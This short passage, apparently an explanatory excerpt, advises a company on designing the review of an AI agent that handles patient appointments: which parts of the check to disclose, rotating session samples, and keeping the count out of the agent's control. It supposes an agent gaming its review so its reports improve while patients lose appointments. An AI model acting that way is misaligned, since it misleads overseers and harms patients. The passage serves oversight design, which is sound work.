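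The company shouldn't keep the whole review secret, because agents can do better work when they know what their checks are for. It can tell the agent the target and how it counts lost appointments, but not which sessions the reviewer will read. It should also keep the count out of the agent's control and change the sample of sessions every month. If the agent's reports keep getting better while patients still arrive to find they have no appointment, the reviewer should suspect that the agent is now working to look good in the review.
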